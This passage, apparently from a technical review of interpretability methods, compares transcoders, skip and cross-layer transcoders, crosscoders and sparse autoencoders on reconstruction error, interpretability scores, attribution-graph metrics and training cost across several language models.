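| 6 | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.135 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.122 | 0.148 | 0.097 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
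| 10 | 0.135 | 0.156 | 0.112 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* reports that after layer 0, the plain transcoder's error is 7 to 21% higher than the SAE's, and its loss increase is also higher. Only the skip transcoders have lower error than the SAEs.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) made the most tightly controlled of these comparisons in *DifFRACT*, using FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator with separate MLPs for image and text tokens. For each MLP at layers 6, 12 and 18, they trained three ReLU transcoders and three ReLU SAEs with the same architecture and training setup, changing only the input. At matched L0, the transcoders' error was similar to the SAEs' or slightly lower.

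The largest advantage for transcoders comes from a model designed to have sparse MLPs. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

A transcoder and an SAE trained on the middle layer, both with 8,192 latents and k = 8, had normalised errors of 0.010 and 0.038 respectively. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's true output vector and the nearest decoder vector was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The ranking was the same at k = 4 and k = 16, and for BatchTopK and Matryoshka variants.

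This model suits a transcoder unusually well because a TopK transcoder of the same width has the same form as the MLP and could in principle copy it exactly. The SAE receives only a sum of eight vectors in 256 dimensions and must identify which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors are in it, using a single linear layer. The result shows that a transcoder can beat an SAE when the MLP's own computation is sparse, but ordinary MLPs are much denser.

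Some ordinary MLPs may be partly like this. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many latents in public transcoders nearly copy a single neuron, especially in later layers. If this copying helped transcoders with reconstruction, they should trail SAEs by less in later layers. On Pythia-160M they trail by more, although Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study that model.

### Why the comparisons disagree

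| Source | Model | Activation function | Measure | Plain transcoder against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | ReLU | Loss | Equal or better |
| Mazur and colleagues | FLUX.1 schnell | ReLU | Error | Equal or slightly better |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | Loss | Worse |
| Paulo and colleagues | Pythia-160M | TopK | Error and loss | Worse after layer 0 |
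| Korznikov and colleagues | Five-layer model with sparse MLPs | TopK | Error | Much better |

*Gemma Scope* offers four possible explanations for its disagreement with Dunefsky and colleagues:

- Transcoders may scale worse than SAEs to larger models or to newer designs, such as Gemma's gated MLPs.
- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- One of the two implementations may contain an error.
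- Other details of training may favour SAEs.

The later comparisons make two of these explanations less likely. Plain transcoders also did worse than SAEs on Pythia-160M, although they had done better on larger Pythia models, and they did about as well as SAEs on FLUX.1, a modern model. Neither model size nor a newer design can therefore explain the whole pattern. An error in the Gemma Scope transcoders is also less likely now that a separate group has found the same ranking.

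The activation function fits the pattern better. Among the ordinary models, transcoders matched or beat SAEs in both comparisons that used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and did worse in both that used JumpReLU or TopK. It is not obvious why a threshold would help SAEs more, and the evidence is only four comparisons on different models. Training SAEs and transcoders on the same MLP with both kinds of activation function would test the idea directly.

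Training differences remain a serious alternative explanation. Paulo and colleagues trained on over 130 times as many tokens as Dunefsky and colleagues, so SAEs may need longer training before their advantage appears.

Part of the SAEs' lead on Gemma may also come from better initialisation. The Gemma Scope SAEs use tied initialisation, which lowered the final error in Gao and colleagues' tests. The transcoders don't, because their encoder and decoder vectors belong to different spaces, and a direction in the MLP's input need not mean anything in its output. The SAEs would still have this advantage in practice unless someone finds an equally good way to initialise transcoders.

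The evidence does not show that a plain transcoder reconstructs an ordinary MLP's output better than an SAE with the same width and L0. The differences are modest, and they favor the transcoder in some comparisons and the SAE in others.

### What the skip connection adds

On Pythia-160M, adding a skip connection to the plain transcoder cuts its error by 24 to 51% in the layers after layer 0. The plain transcoder has higher error than the SAE there, but with the skip connection its error is 17 to 48% lower than the SAE's.

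The term that the skip connection adds, Sx, can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

Sx = sum over i of σᵢ (vᵢ·x) uᵢ

Each piece reads one direction vᵢ and writes one direction uᵢ, as a latent does. The difference is that vᵢ·x can be negative and is almost never zero. Ordinary latents can reproduce a piece in pairs, because

vᵢ·x = ReLU(vᵢ·x) − ReLU(−vᵢ·x)

One latent in the pair handles positive values and the other handles negative values, so exactly one is active on almost every token. A matrix with r pieces therefore needs 2r latents and adds r to L0. For Pythia-160M, r can be as large as 768, which would require 1,536 latents, or about 5% of a dictionary with 32,768. But 768 of them would be active on every token, which is 24 times the number allowed at k = 32. Even if 50 pieces accounted for most of the matrix's output, counting them would raise L0 from 32 to 82.

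A dense matrix adds this hidden capacity only if it bypasses the sparse bottleneck. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only an MLP's most active neurons and trained a dense matrix to correct the result. Their matrix acts on the output of the selected neurons, so it changes the vector each neuron contributes but not the number of active units. When they also added a skip connection from the layer's input, the normalised error fell but the KL divergence did not, so in that setting the skip connection improved parts of the output that had little effect on the model's predictions.

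In Paulo and colleagues' transcoders, the skip connection reduced both error and loss, but not always together. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had lower error than SAEs at all eight reported layers, but the same loss increase at three of them. These loss figures seem to be rounded to the nearest half percentage point, which might hide small differences.

There is a reasonable case for leaving S out of L0. Researchers limit the number of active latents so that people have fewer things to interpret on each token, but S is the same on every token, so people only need to understand it once. S also fits into circuit analysis, because an upstream latent's effect on a later latent through S is a fixed weight times the upstream activation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) argue that S can carry linear structure and leave the latents to represent what is new or nonlinear.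 They found that adding S improved the tradeoff between error and L0 for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on Gemma 3.

But the skip connection makes the comparison with SAEs uneven. An SAE cannot have the same connection, because its input is also its target, so setting S to the identity matrix would give a perfect reconstruction without any latents. A fairer control would add a linear map from the MLP's *input* to the SAE's reconstruction of the MLP's output. If this SAE performed as well as the skip transcoder, the linear map would explain the skip transcoder's advantage. None of the comparisons above includes this control, and Paulo and colleagues leave a comparison with a purely linear approximation of the MLP to future work.

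### Does the gap change with width?

Paulo and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents. They used k = 32, 64 and 128, but omitted 128 at the middle width. At every width, skip transcoders had a smaller loss increase and a higher automated interpretability score than SAEs and plain transcoders.

These results cannot show whether the advantage is constant or growing, because the widths cover only a factor of four. Over that range, a difference of 0.05 between two architectures' exponents would change the ratio of their reducible errors by only 7%, and a difference of 0.02 would change it by 3%.

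The noise is probably larger than that. At 32,768 latents, the plain transcoder's loss increase rises from 1.23% to 1.46% when k doubles from 32 to 64, although more active latents should lower it. Noise of 19% or more would hide any plausible difference in exponent.

The scaling law has three unknowns for each architecture, so fitting it to three widths would match them exactly and leave no data to test the fit. At k = 128 there are only two widths, too few to determine the unknowns. The law describes reconstruction error, but the plot shows loss.

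The loss increases that the paper tabulates do not help, because the width changes together with the model:

| Model | Width | k | SAE loss increase | Skip transcoder loss increase | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 0.73% | 34% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 0.59% | 25% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | 0.43% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | 1.00% | 33% |
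| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | 0.53% | 67% |

The largest reduction, on Gemma, is probably due to a bad baseline. The Gemma SAEs explain only 17 to 22% of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 58 to 93% on Llama at the same width and k. The skip transcoders on Gemma explain 67 to 82%. An SAE that receives its own target as input should not reconstruct it so badly, so something probably went wrong in training. Dead latents are one possibility, since Paulo and colleagues used no auxiliary loss to revive them.

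In theory, a skip connection could produce a constant gap. Suppose that S accounts for a share s of the target's variance, and that the dictionary's error on the rest follows the same law as before. The total error is then

error = (1 − s)·(A·n^(−b) + e)

If the skip connection lowered the constant A and the floor e by the same proportion and left the exponent unchanged, the ratio between the two errors would be the same at every width. A dictionary without a skip connection could then never reach the lowest errors of one that has it. The gap might instead shrink with width, if a wide enough dictionary represented the linear part with its own latents. It could also grow, if the skip connection removed the part of the output whose error falls most slowly as latents are added.

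Whatever its trend, the gap is large relative to the number of parameters the connection adds. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M's residual stream have an apparent exponent of about 0.11. If SAEs on its MLP outputs scaled at the same rate, they would need to be about five times as wide to lower error by 17%, the gap at layers 2 and 10. S adds only as many parameters as 384 latents.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 may already provide better data for this question. For each of five Gemma 3 models, it includes SAEs on MLP outputs and transcoders with and without skip connections at four layers, with about 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 latents and target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. McDougall and colleagues do not report matched errors for transcoders and SAEs, but anyone could compute them from the released weights. They would first need to check that the reconstruction targets match, because the SAEs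 reconstruct the MLP's output after a normalisation step. Over this 16-fold range of widths, a difference of 0.05 between the transcoder and SAE exponents would change the ratio of their reducible errors by about 15%.

### Are individual latents better?

A transcoder with a similar error to an SAE could still explain the MLP better per latent if its latents were easier to interpret or if fewer of them were needed for a particular behaviour.

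Paulo and colleagues scored the interpretability of about 500 latents from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it. The model then used the explanation to judge which new passages would activate the latent (detection) and whether the highlighted words in a passage were the ones that activated it (fuzzing). For Pythia-160M at k = 32, the average of the two scores was 72% for the SAE, 82% for the plain transcoder and 84% for the skip transcoder. Switching to a transcoder therefore accounts for most of the improvement in interpretability. The improvement in reconstruction comes from the skip connection.

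The transcoder reads the MLP's input, while the SAE reads its output, so the transcoder's latents may score better just because the input is easier to describe. To control for this, Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE trained on the MLP's input instead. They rated 50 random latents from each without knowing which dictionary a latent came from. Both dictionaries were trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M and had similar L0 values (48 for the SAE and 44 for the transcoder).

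| Rating | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 latents each, a difference this small could easily be chance. The gap was clearer among interpretable latents that responded to a single token regardless of context, with 16 in the SAE and 6 in the transcoder. This is plausible because the SAE has to reconstruct the information about the current token in the MLP's input, while the transcoder needs only what affects the MLP's output. The two studies used different models and rating methods, but together they suggest that much of the higher interpretability score comes from which activations the encoder takes as input.

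Dunefsky and colleagues also tested how many latents a specific behaviour needs. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to predict a later year, and its layer 10 MLP is important for this. They ranked the transcoder's latents by how much their activations varied across 100 such prompts, kept the top few and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, because that latent raised the probability of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP. The test did not include an SAE.

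### Against autoencoders on the residual stream

A transcoder usually disturbs the model less than a residual-stream SAE, mainly because it replaces less. After 12 layers, the residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The SAE has to reconstruct the whole sum, while a transcoder at the 12th layer reconstructs one of the 25 terms and leaves the others exact.

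Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 10 and the MLP's output has a variance of 1. If both dictionaries have a normalised error of 0.2, the SAE adds a squared error of 2.0 to the stream and the transcoder adds 0.2. The SAE would need a normalised error of 0.02 to add as little error as the transcoder. Gao and colleagues fitted far higher floors, from 0.16 to 0.20, for TopK dictionaries on GPT-4.

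In Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream had roughly the same normalised error as SAEs on MLP and attention outputs, but consistently increased the loss more. These are all SAEs, so the difference comes from the site, not from transcoders.

Giving the two dictionaries the same target does not make their errors comparable. Adding the identity matrix to S gives a skip transcoder the SAE's target, but the identity matrix copies the stream from before the MLP without using any latents. Making that copy with latents would take d active latents per token, by the count used above for S. A low error on this target is therefore mostly due to the copying.

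Paulo and colleagues nevertheless recommend training transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs. Their experiments use SAEs on MLP outputs, so their results do not directly support this recommendation. They base it on earlier work, which found that residual-stream SAEs at neighbouring layers learn very similar latents, whereas SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. A concept that stays in the residual stream for ten layers may take up a latent in each of ten residual-stream SAEs. For the same total number of latents, a set of transcoders should therefore contain fewer duplicates.

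Transcoders describe only what the MLPs write to the residual stream. When attention heads move a concept from another token, an SAE trained on the residual stream can represent it directly, but a set of transcoders can show only its later effects on MLPs. The better choice therefore depends on whether the aim is to describe what the model represents at one point or how its MLPs change that representation.

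### Substituting a dictionary at every layer

Using dictionaries at every MLP layer at once is a harder test, because each layer then works with the errors of the earlier ones. SAEs only compress the outputs of the original MLPs, which still have to run, while transcoders replace the MLPs entirely. If both sets raised the loss by the same amount, the transcoders would account for more, because they would have replaced the computation as well as its output.

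This is also what makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits, even where their error is no lower. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct effect of one latent on a later one is

effect = activation of the earlier latent × (its decoder vector · the later latent's encoder vector)

The product in brackets depends only on the dictionaries' weights, so it is the same for every input. The corresponding weight between SAE latents on either side of an MLP changes from token to token because the effect passes through the MLP's neurons.

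The single-layer results for Pythia-160M give a rough estimate of the total increase in loss from using dictionaries at all 12 layers. Averaged over the six layers in the table, loss increases by 1.0% for SAEs, 1.2% for plain transcoders and 0.8% for skip transcoders. If these increases simply added up over the 12 layers, the totals would be about 12%, 14% and 9%. The real totals could be higher, because a transcoder trained on exact inputs would receive inputs shifted by earlier errors. The original MLPs would receive shifted inputs too, but would still compute the right function of them.

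Two examples from Dunefsky and colleagues show how these errors can build up. One latent in the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small responds to "caught" when it is a participle. In the original model, its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0, so most of the distinction was lost. The activation of another latent, which responds to semicolons in citations, fell from about 12 to 5 on two test phrases. These are only two latents, and their transcoders may have had little training. Still, neither error would show up in a test that replaces one layer at a time.

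Full sets of SAEs have a similar problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M and kept each SAE's reconstruction error as an extra component. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model.

There is little evidence on whether transcoders or SAEs do better when substituted at every layer at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports a test that replaces all four MLPs of a small language model at once, but it compares per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with a decomposition of the model's weights, not with SAEs. A direct test would replace every MLP output with its SAE reconstruction, then replace every MLP with a transcoder, using the same width and L0 at each layer. Running the transcoders with and without skip connections would show how much of any advantage comes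 from those dense linear maps.

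## Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

A set of per-layer transcoders may use several latents for one concept, because each transcoder has to reconstruct its own MLP's output and successive MLPs often write the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this repetition occurs because the residual stream in many models grows roughly exponentially in size from layer to layer, so an early layer's output would fade relative to the rest unless later MLPs amplified it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoders show a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer-1 latents replace the whole path, because they can write to all later layers directly.

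In the simplest scaling model, repeating concepts across layers shifts the error curve without changing its exponent. If a per-layer set uses m latents for each concept and a cross-layer transcoder uses one, the per-layer set needs m times the width to reach the same error, where m is at most the number of layers. The exponents would differ only if m changed with width, for example because the rarer concepts that wide dictionaries capture need less amplification.

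### Error and output fidelity as width grows

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on an 18-layer research model whose first layer has no MLP. The total width over all layers ranged from 300,000 to 10 million latents on the 18-layer model and from 300,000 to 30 million on Haiku. The table gives their results at the largest sizes.

| Model | Latents over all layers | Training tokens | L0 over all layers | Normalised error |
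|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | About 3 billion | 88 | 0.115 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | About 16 billion | 235 | 0.217 |

Reconstruction error fell as the dictionaries got wider. L0 stayed roughly constant on the 18-layer model, but on Haiku L0 fell too, because the wider dictionaries were trained with a higher sparsity penalty. The wider Haiku dictionaries therefore had fewer active latents, so a plot of their error against width would be flatter than one at a fixed L0.

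A scaling exponent is hard to estimate from either series. Ameisen and colleagues published the errors at smaller sizes only as plots and fitted no scaling law. They increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of latents, but the larger dictionaries may still have been undertrained. The widest dictionary on the 18-layer model has about 590,000 latents per layer and saw 3 billion tokens, while Koriagin and colleagues' autoencoder with 128,000 latents was still improving at 1.28 billion tokens.

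Ameisen and colleagues measured output fidelity by replacing every MLP output in the 18-layer model with its reconstruction and leaving the attention layers running normally. With the 10-million-latent transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

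The per-layer transcoders had 300,000, 1 million, 3 million or 10 million latents, counted over all layers. At equal total width, the cross-layer transcoders matched the original model more often than the per-layer ones and had a lower KL divergence. They also had a better tradeoff between error and L0, and higher scores on two automated tests of interpretability. The sizes of these gaps appear only in plots.

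The other baseline was the model's own neurons, with activations below a threshold set to zero. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues did not test SAEs on the residual stream, so their results don't directly show whether transcoders are more faithful per latent than those SAEs.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two architectures by the quality of their attribution graphs. An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the output, and an error node for each layer and token. The error node represents the part of the MLP output that the dictionary did not reconstruct. Each edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another, with attention patterns held fixed.

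To score a graph, they take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to add up to 1. Two scores then measure how much of the influence on the output avoids the error nodes:

- **Completeness** is the share of a node's input that comes from latents and embeddings instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output.
- **Replacement** is the share of influence that travels all the way from the embeddings to the output without starting at an error node.

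Completeness counts each step that the dictionary explains, while replacement counts only paths that it explains from end to end. The next table shows Ameisen and colleagues' figures for the largest dictionaries on the 18-layer model.

| Dictionary, 10 million latents | Completeness, first example | Replacement, first example | Average path length, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
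| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two scores come from graphs for a single prompt about interviews with patent examiners, and the path lengths come from graphs for an analogy about capital cities. Ameisen and colleagues offer them as illustrations. They also computed averages over 260 prompts, but published those as plots. They say that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores the most, and that adding latents gave large but diminishing returns. This confirms the direction of the difference in the examples but not its size.

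The two scores are mathematically related, and the relation helps to explain the gap in replacement. Suppose someone traces influence backward from the output, moving at each node to one of its inputs with a probability equal to that input's share. Every trace ends at an embedding or at an error node. If a trace takes N steps on average, C is the completeness and R is the replacement score, then

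1 − R = N·(1 − C)

The left side is the chance that a trace ends at an error node. The right side is the number of steps multiplied by the average chance of reaching an error node at each step. This follows from Zhuo and colleagues' definitions, where the average for C covers the output and every active latent.

In the patent example, N is about 1.95 for the cross-layer transcoder and 2.9 for the per-layer ones. If the per-layer graph kept its completeness of 0.78 but its N fell to 1.95, its replacement score would be about 0.57. Shorter paths therefore account for about 0.20 of the 0.24 gap between the two scores, and better coverage at each step accounts for about 0.04.

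This is one prompt, but it suggests that a replacement score may not reliably measure reconstruction quality. A cross-layer latent shortens paths by design, which raises the score whether or not the original model uses the same shortcut.

The replacement score can also fall while output fidelity improves. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025) fine-tuned a set of per-layer transcoders with skip connections on GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The normalised error hardly changed, from 0.226 to 0.230.

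### Counting parameters and training cost

All of Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons above are at equal total width, which favours the cross-layer transcoder because each of its latents is larger. In a model with L layers, a cross-layer latent has one encoder vector and on average (L + 1)/2 decoder vectors. A per-layer latent has one of each. The ratio of their parameters is

(1 + (L + 1)/2) / 2 = (L + 3)/4

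With the same number of parameters, a per-layer set can therefore have (L + 3)/4 times as many latents as a cross-layer transcoder. The last column of the next table estimates how much the extra latents would lower its error, assuming that error falls as n^(−0.16). Zhuo and colleagues measured this exponent for a cross-layer transcoder, and nobody has published one for per-layer sets.

| Model | MLP layers | Decoder vectors per cross-layer latent | Parameters relative to a per-layer latent | Reduction in per-layer error at equal parameters |
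|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 6.5 | 3.75 | 19% |
| 18-layer model | 17 | 9 | 5 | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 13.5 | 7.25 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 18.5 | 9.75 | 31% |

On Qwen3-8B-Base, a cross-layer transcoder makes better use of its parameters than a set of per-layer transcoders only if its error at equal width is at least 31% lower. This threshold rises with model depth, so an advantage on a shallow model may not carry over to a deep one.

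Counting parameters instead of latents does not affect the exponent, however. L is fixed for a given model, so the change multiplies every width of one architecture by the same number. This shifts the offset between the two architectures and could even reverse it.

Cross-layer transcoders for large models are very big. The one that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base has about 94 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the model itself. A set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents, 1.18 million, would have about 9.7 billion parameters.

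Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on 1 billion tokens with one H100 GPU. For 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens on Gemma 2 9B, they estimate about 3,800 hours. If training time is proportional to parameter count, a per-layer set with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B would take about 29 hours.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the architectures at equal training compute. Cross-layer transcoders did better on some metrics and about as well on others. The researchers attribute this to cross-layer transcoders needing far fewer latents for a given level of performance, which makes up for the compute each latent requires.

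If wider dictionaries also train for longer, a comparison at equal training compute is more favorable to the cross-layer transcoder than one at equal parameters. When the number of steps grows in proportion to width, total compute grows as the square of the width. On the 18-layer model, a per-layer set trained with the same compute as the cross-layer transcoder could then have only √5, or about 2.2, times as many latents, instead of five times as many. Ameisen and colleagues scaled their training steps almost in proportion to width, but they do not say whether they also did this for the per-layer sets.

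Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues matched parameter counts more directly. They compared cross-layer transcoders of width 32,768 with per-layer transcoders of width 131,072 on GPT-2. These widths give the per-layer sets about 7% more parameters. They trained both on 100 million tokens and computed replacement scores on 260 prompts. The cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher at a given L0, but the researchers describe the per-layer ones as "not dramatically worse". They found the same ranking on Llama 3.2 1B.

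The short training may have raised the per-layer transcoders' error. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, stopping at 128 million tokens instead of 1.28 billion raised the error of an autoencoder with 128,000 latents by 17%, and that of one with 32,000 latents by 6%. A transcoder four times as wide could be affected in the same way, unless cross-layer transcoders are slow to train for other reasons.

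Designs that use less compute can capture some of the benefit. A skip connection lets a latent's output influence later reconstructions, much as extra decoder vectors would. On GPT-2, adding skip connections to per-layer transcoders lowered their error but did not significantly raise their replacement scores. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this is because the connections pass on errors from earlier layers as well as the output of earlier latents, and the score counts only the latents' contribution. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped overall, but less than switching to a cross-layer transcoder.

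They also tried an "incremental" cross-layer transcoder, in which latents from different layers share the decoder vectors that write to a given layer. This removes most of the extra parameters:

D(ℓ′→ℓ) = D(ℓ) for every earlier layer ℓ′

This design did about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, and it matched ordinary cross-layer transcoders when a skip connection was added. If the result holds on larger models, much of the cross-layer advantage would not require a separate decoder vector for every pair of layers.

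Sparse decoding can avoid almost all the extra arithmetic from a cross-layer transcoder's additional decoder vectors. The simple approach, dense decoding, multiplies every latent's activation by its decoder vectors, even when the activation is zero, while sparse decoding reads only the vectors of active latents. Zhuo and colleagues give formulas for the number of operations in a training step. With 36 layers, 32,768 latents per layer and 360 active latents, a cross-layer transcoder needs about 14 times as many operations as a per-layer set under dense decoding, but less than 2% more under sparse decoding. Nearly all the operations under sparse decoding are in the encoder, which is the same size in both.

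Sparse decoding made their training steps 2.9 times as fast, a much smaller speedup than the reduction in arithmetic would suggest, because memory access and communication between GPUs also take time. With sparse decoding, cross-layer transcoders don't need much more arithmetic than per-layer ones, but they still need far more memory to hold their parameters.

If Zhuo and colleagues' 360 active latents were spread evenly over the layers, the average MLP output would be a sum of contributions from 185 latents, compared with 10 in a per-layer set with the same total L0. For a researcher reading a graph, the right count is probably 360 in both cases, since each latent needs interpreting only once. The counts of 185 and 10 are more relevant for judging how sparse the description of a single layer is.

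### Crosscoders and residual-stream autoencoders

The nearest thing to a comparison with residual-stream SAEs involves a related architecture. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model. A crosscoder is a single dictionary whose latents read the residual stream at every layer and reconstruct it at every layer. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ,

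f = ReLU(sum over ℓ of W(ℓ) x(ℓ) + β),  x̂(ℓ) = D(ℓ) f + μ(ℓ)

They compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one for each layer. They used the same L1 coefficient for both and varied the number of latents and training steps to find the best combination at each compute budget. They describe this work as preliminary.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. It also had a much better tradeoff between squared error and L0 when they counted active latents over the whole model. They conclude that the residual stream contains a lot of repeated structure, which the SAEs have to learn separately at each layer.

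At large budgets, the crosscoder was about half as efficient as the SAEs per unit of training compute. Each of its latents has an encoder and a decoder vector for every layer, so at equal total width it has 18 times as many parameters as the SAEs. If both trained for the same number of steps, these figures would imply that the SAEs needed about nine times as many latents in total to reach the same loss. The number of steps varied, so the actual ratio could be smaller.

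They also tested a version closer to a cross-layer transcoder, with latents that read the residual stream at one layer and reconstruct it at that layer and all later ones. It needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder to reach the same loss, which reduces the full crosscoder's ninefold width advantage over separate SAEs to roughly two to three times. It was slightly less compute-efficient than the SAEs and slightly more so than the full crosscoder. However, they used dense decoding, and sparse decoding might have made it more efficient than both.

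These multipliers apply to a loss that adds an L1 penalty to the squared error, not to error at a fixed L0. The penalty counts a latent in every layer it writes to, in proportion to the norm of its decoder vector there, whereas L0 counts each active latent once. This is why the crosscoder's advantage looked even larger when measured by L0.

The results partly support sharing latents between layers but do not show that transcoders beat residual-stream SAEs. Both dictionaries here reconstruct the residual stream, which repeats more from layer to layer than MLP outputs do, so sharing latents should help less in a transcoder.

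### TopK and JumpReLU in cross-layer transcoders

Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, all with 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion training tokens. One version of TopK keeps the 10 most active latents in each layer for each token. The other, which they propose, keeps the 360 most active across all 36 layers. BatchTopK selects latents across all layers and all tokens in a batch together. The table gives errors on held-out data, except in the BatchTopK training row. The graph scores are averages over 100 prompts.

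| Activation scheme | L0 over all layers | Normalised error | Dead latents | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.3217 | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| BatchTopK, with fixed thresholds | 289 | 0.2904 | not given | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK, during training | 360 | 0.2698 | 3.0% | not given | not given |
| TopK, 10 latents in each layer | 360 | 0.2764 | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
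| TopK, shared budget | 360 | 0.2707 | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Sharing the budget of active latents across layers lowers TopK's error by 2%. Error falls so slowly with width that matching this reduction would take about 14% more latents. When every layer has the same budget, error exceeds 40% in layers 15 to 19 and is below 4% in the last layer. With a shared budget, most layers from 10 to 22 receive 12 to 14 active latents, and the last layer receives fewer than one on average. Compared with equal budgets, error falls in 27 layers and rises by up to 2.2 percentage points in the last nine.

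BatchTopK does slightly better still during training, but its error rises when fixed thresholds replace selection by batch. Part of the increase comes from L0 falling from 360 to 289. Zhuo and colleagues found that error varies with the number of active latents as k^(−0.13), so this drop should raise error from 0.270 to about 0.278. The remaining rise, to 0.290, must come from the thresholds. Zhuo and colleagues set each latent's threshold from batches in which that latent was active, which makes it too high for latents that are active only in bursts. Bussmann and colleagues used one threshold for all latents, which should be less vulnerable to this problem.

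JumpReLU has the highest error by far, 19% above TopK with a shared budget, even though it uses 26% more active latents. Dead latents could explain a good part of the gap. JumpReLU has 58.8% of its latents alive and TopK has 96.8%. If error depends on the number of live latents with an exponent of 0.16, the expected ratio of errors is

(0.588 / 0.968)^(−0.16) ≈ 1.08

The measured ratio is 1.19. On a log scale, dead latents would account for about 46% of the gap. But JumpReLU's larger L0 should have lowered its error by about 3%, so the gap to explain is larger. Dead latents would then account for about 39% of it, and JumpReLU's error would still be about 13% higher than expected. This estimate assumes that JumpReLU's error falls with width as fast as TopK's and that its dead latents are spread evenly over the layers.

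The rest of the gap may come from the training recipe. Zhuo and colleagues trained JumpReLU with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target L0. The penalty weakened as L0 approached the target of 360, and L0 stalled at 452. They also found that many latents died if L0 fell too quickly.

Other groups using the tanh penalty got better results from JumpReLU. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with this penalty modestly outperformed the alternatives they tried. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that it gave the best cross-layer transcoders in their tests on GPT-2, but they warn that JumpReLU needs careful tuning and that poor settings can kill many latents. The ranking of JumpReLU and TopK in cross-layer transcoders thus seems to depend on the training recipe, as it does in autoencoders.

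The graph scores and the errors give different rankings. JumpReLU has the highest error but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to JumpReLU's extra active latents, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes.

The two scores imply an average path length of 3.8 to 4.0 steps for all four schemes, so path length explains little of the difference in replacement score here. About four-fifths of the replacement gap between the two TopK versions comes from one version's higher completeness. But in the patent example from Ameisen and colleagues, most of the gap between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders came from path length. A difference of 0.04 in replacement score between two cross-layer transcoders may therefore be better evidence about reconstruction than a much larger difference between a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder.

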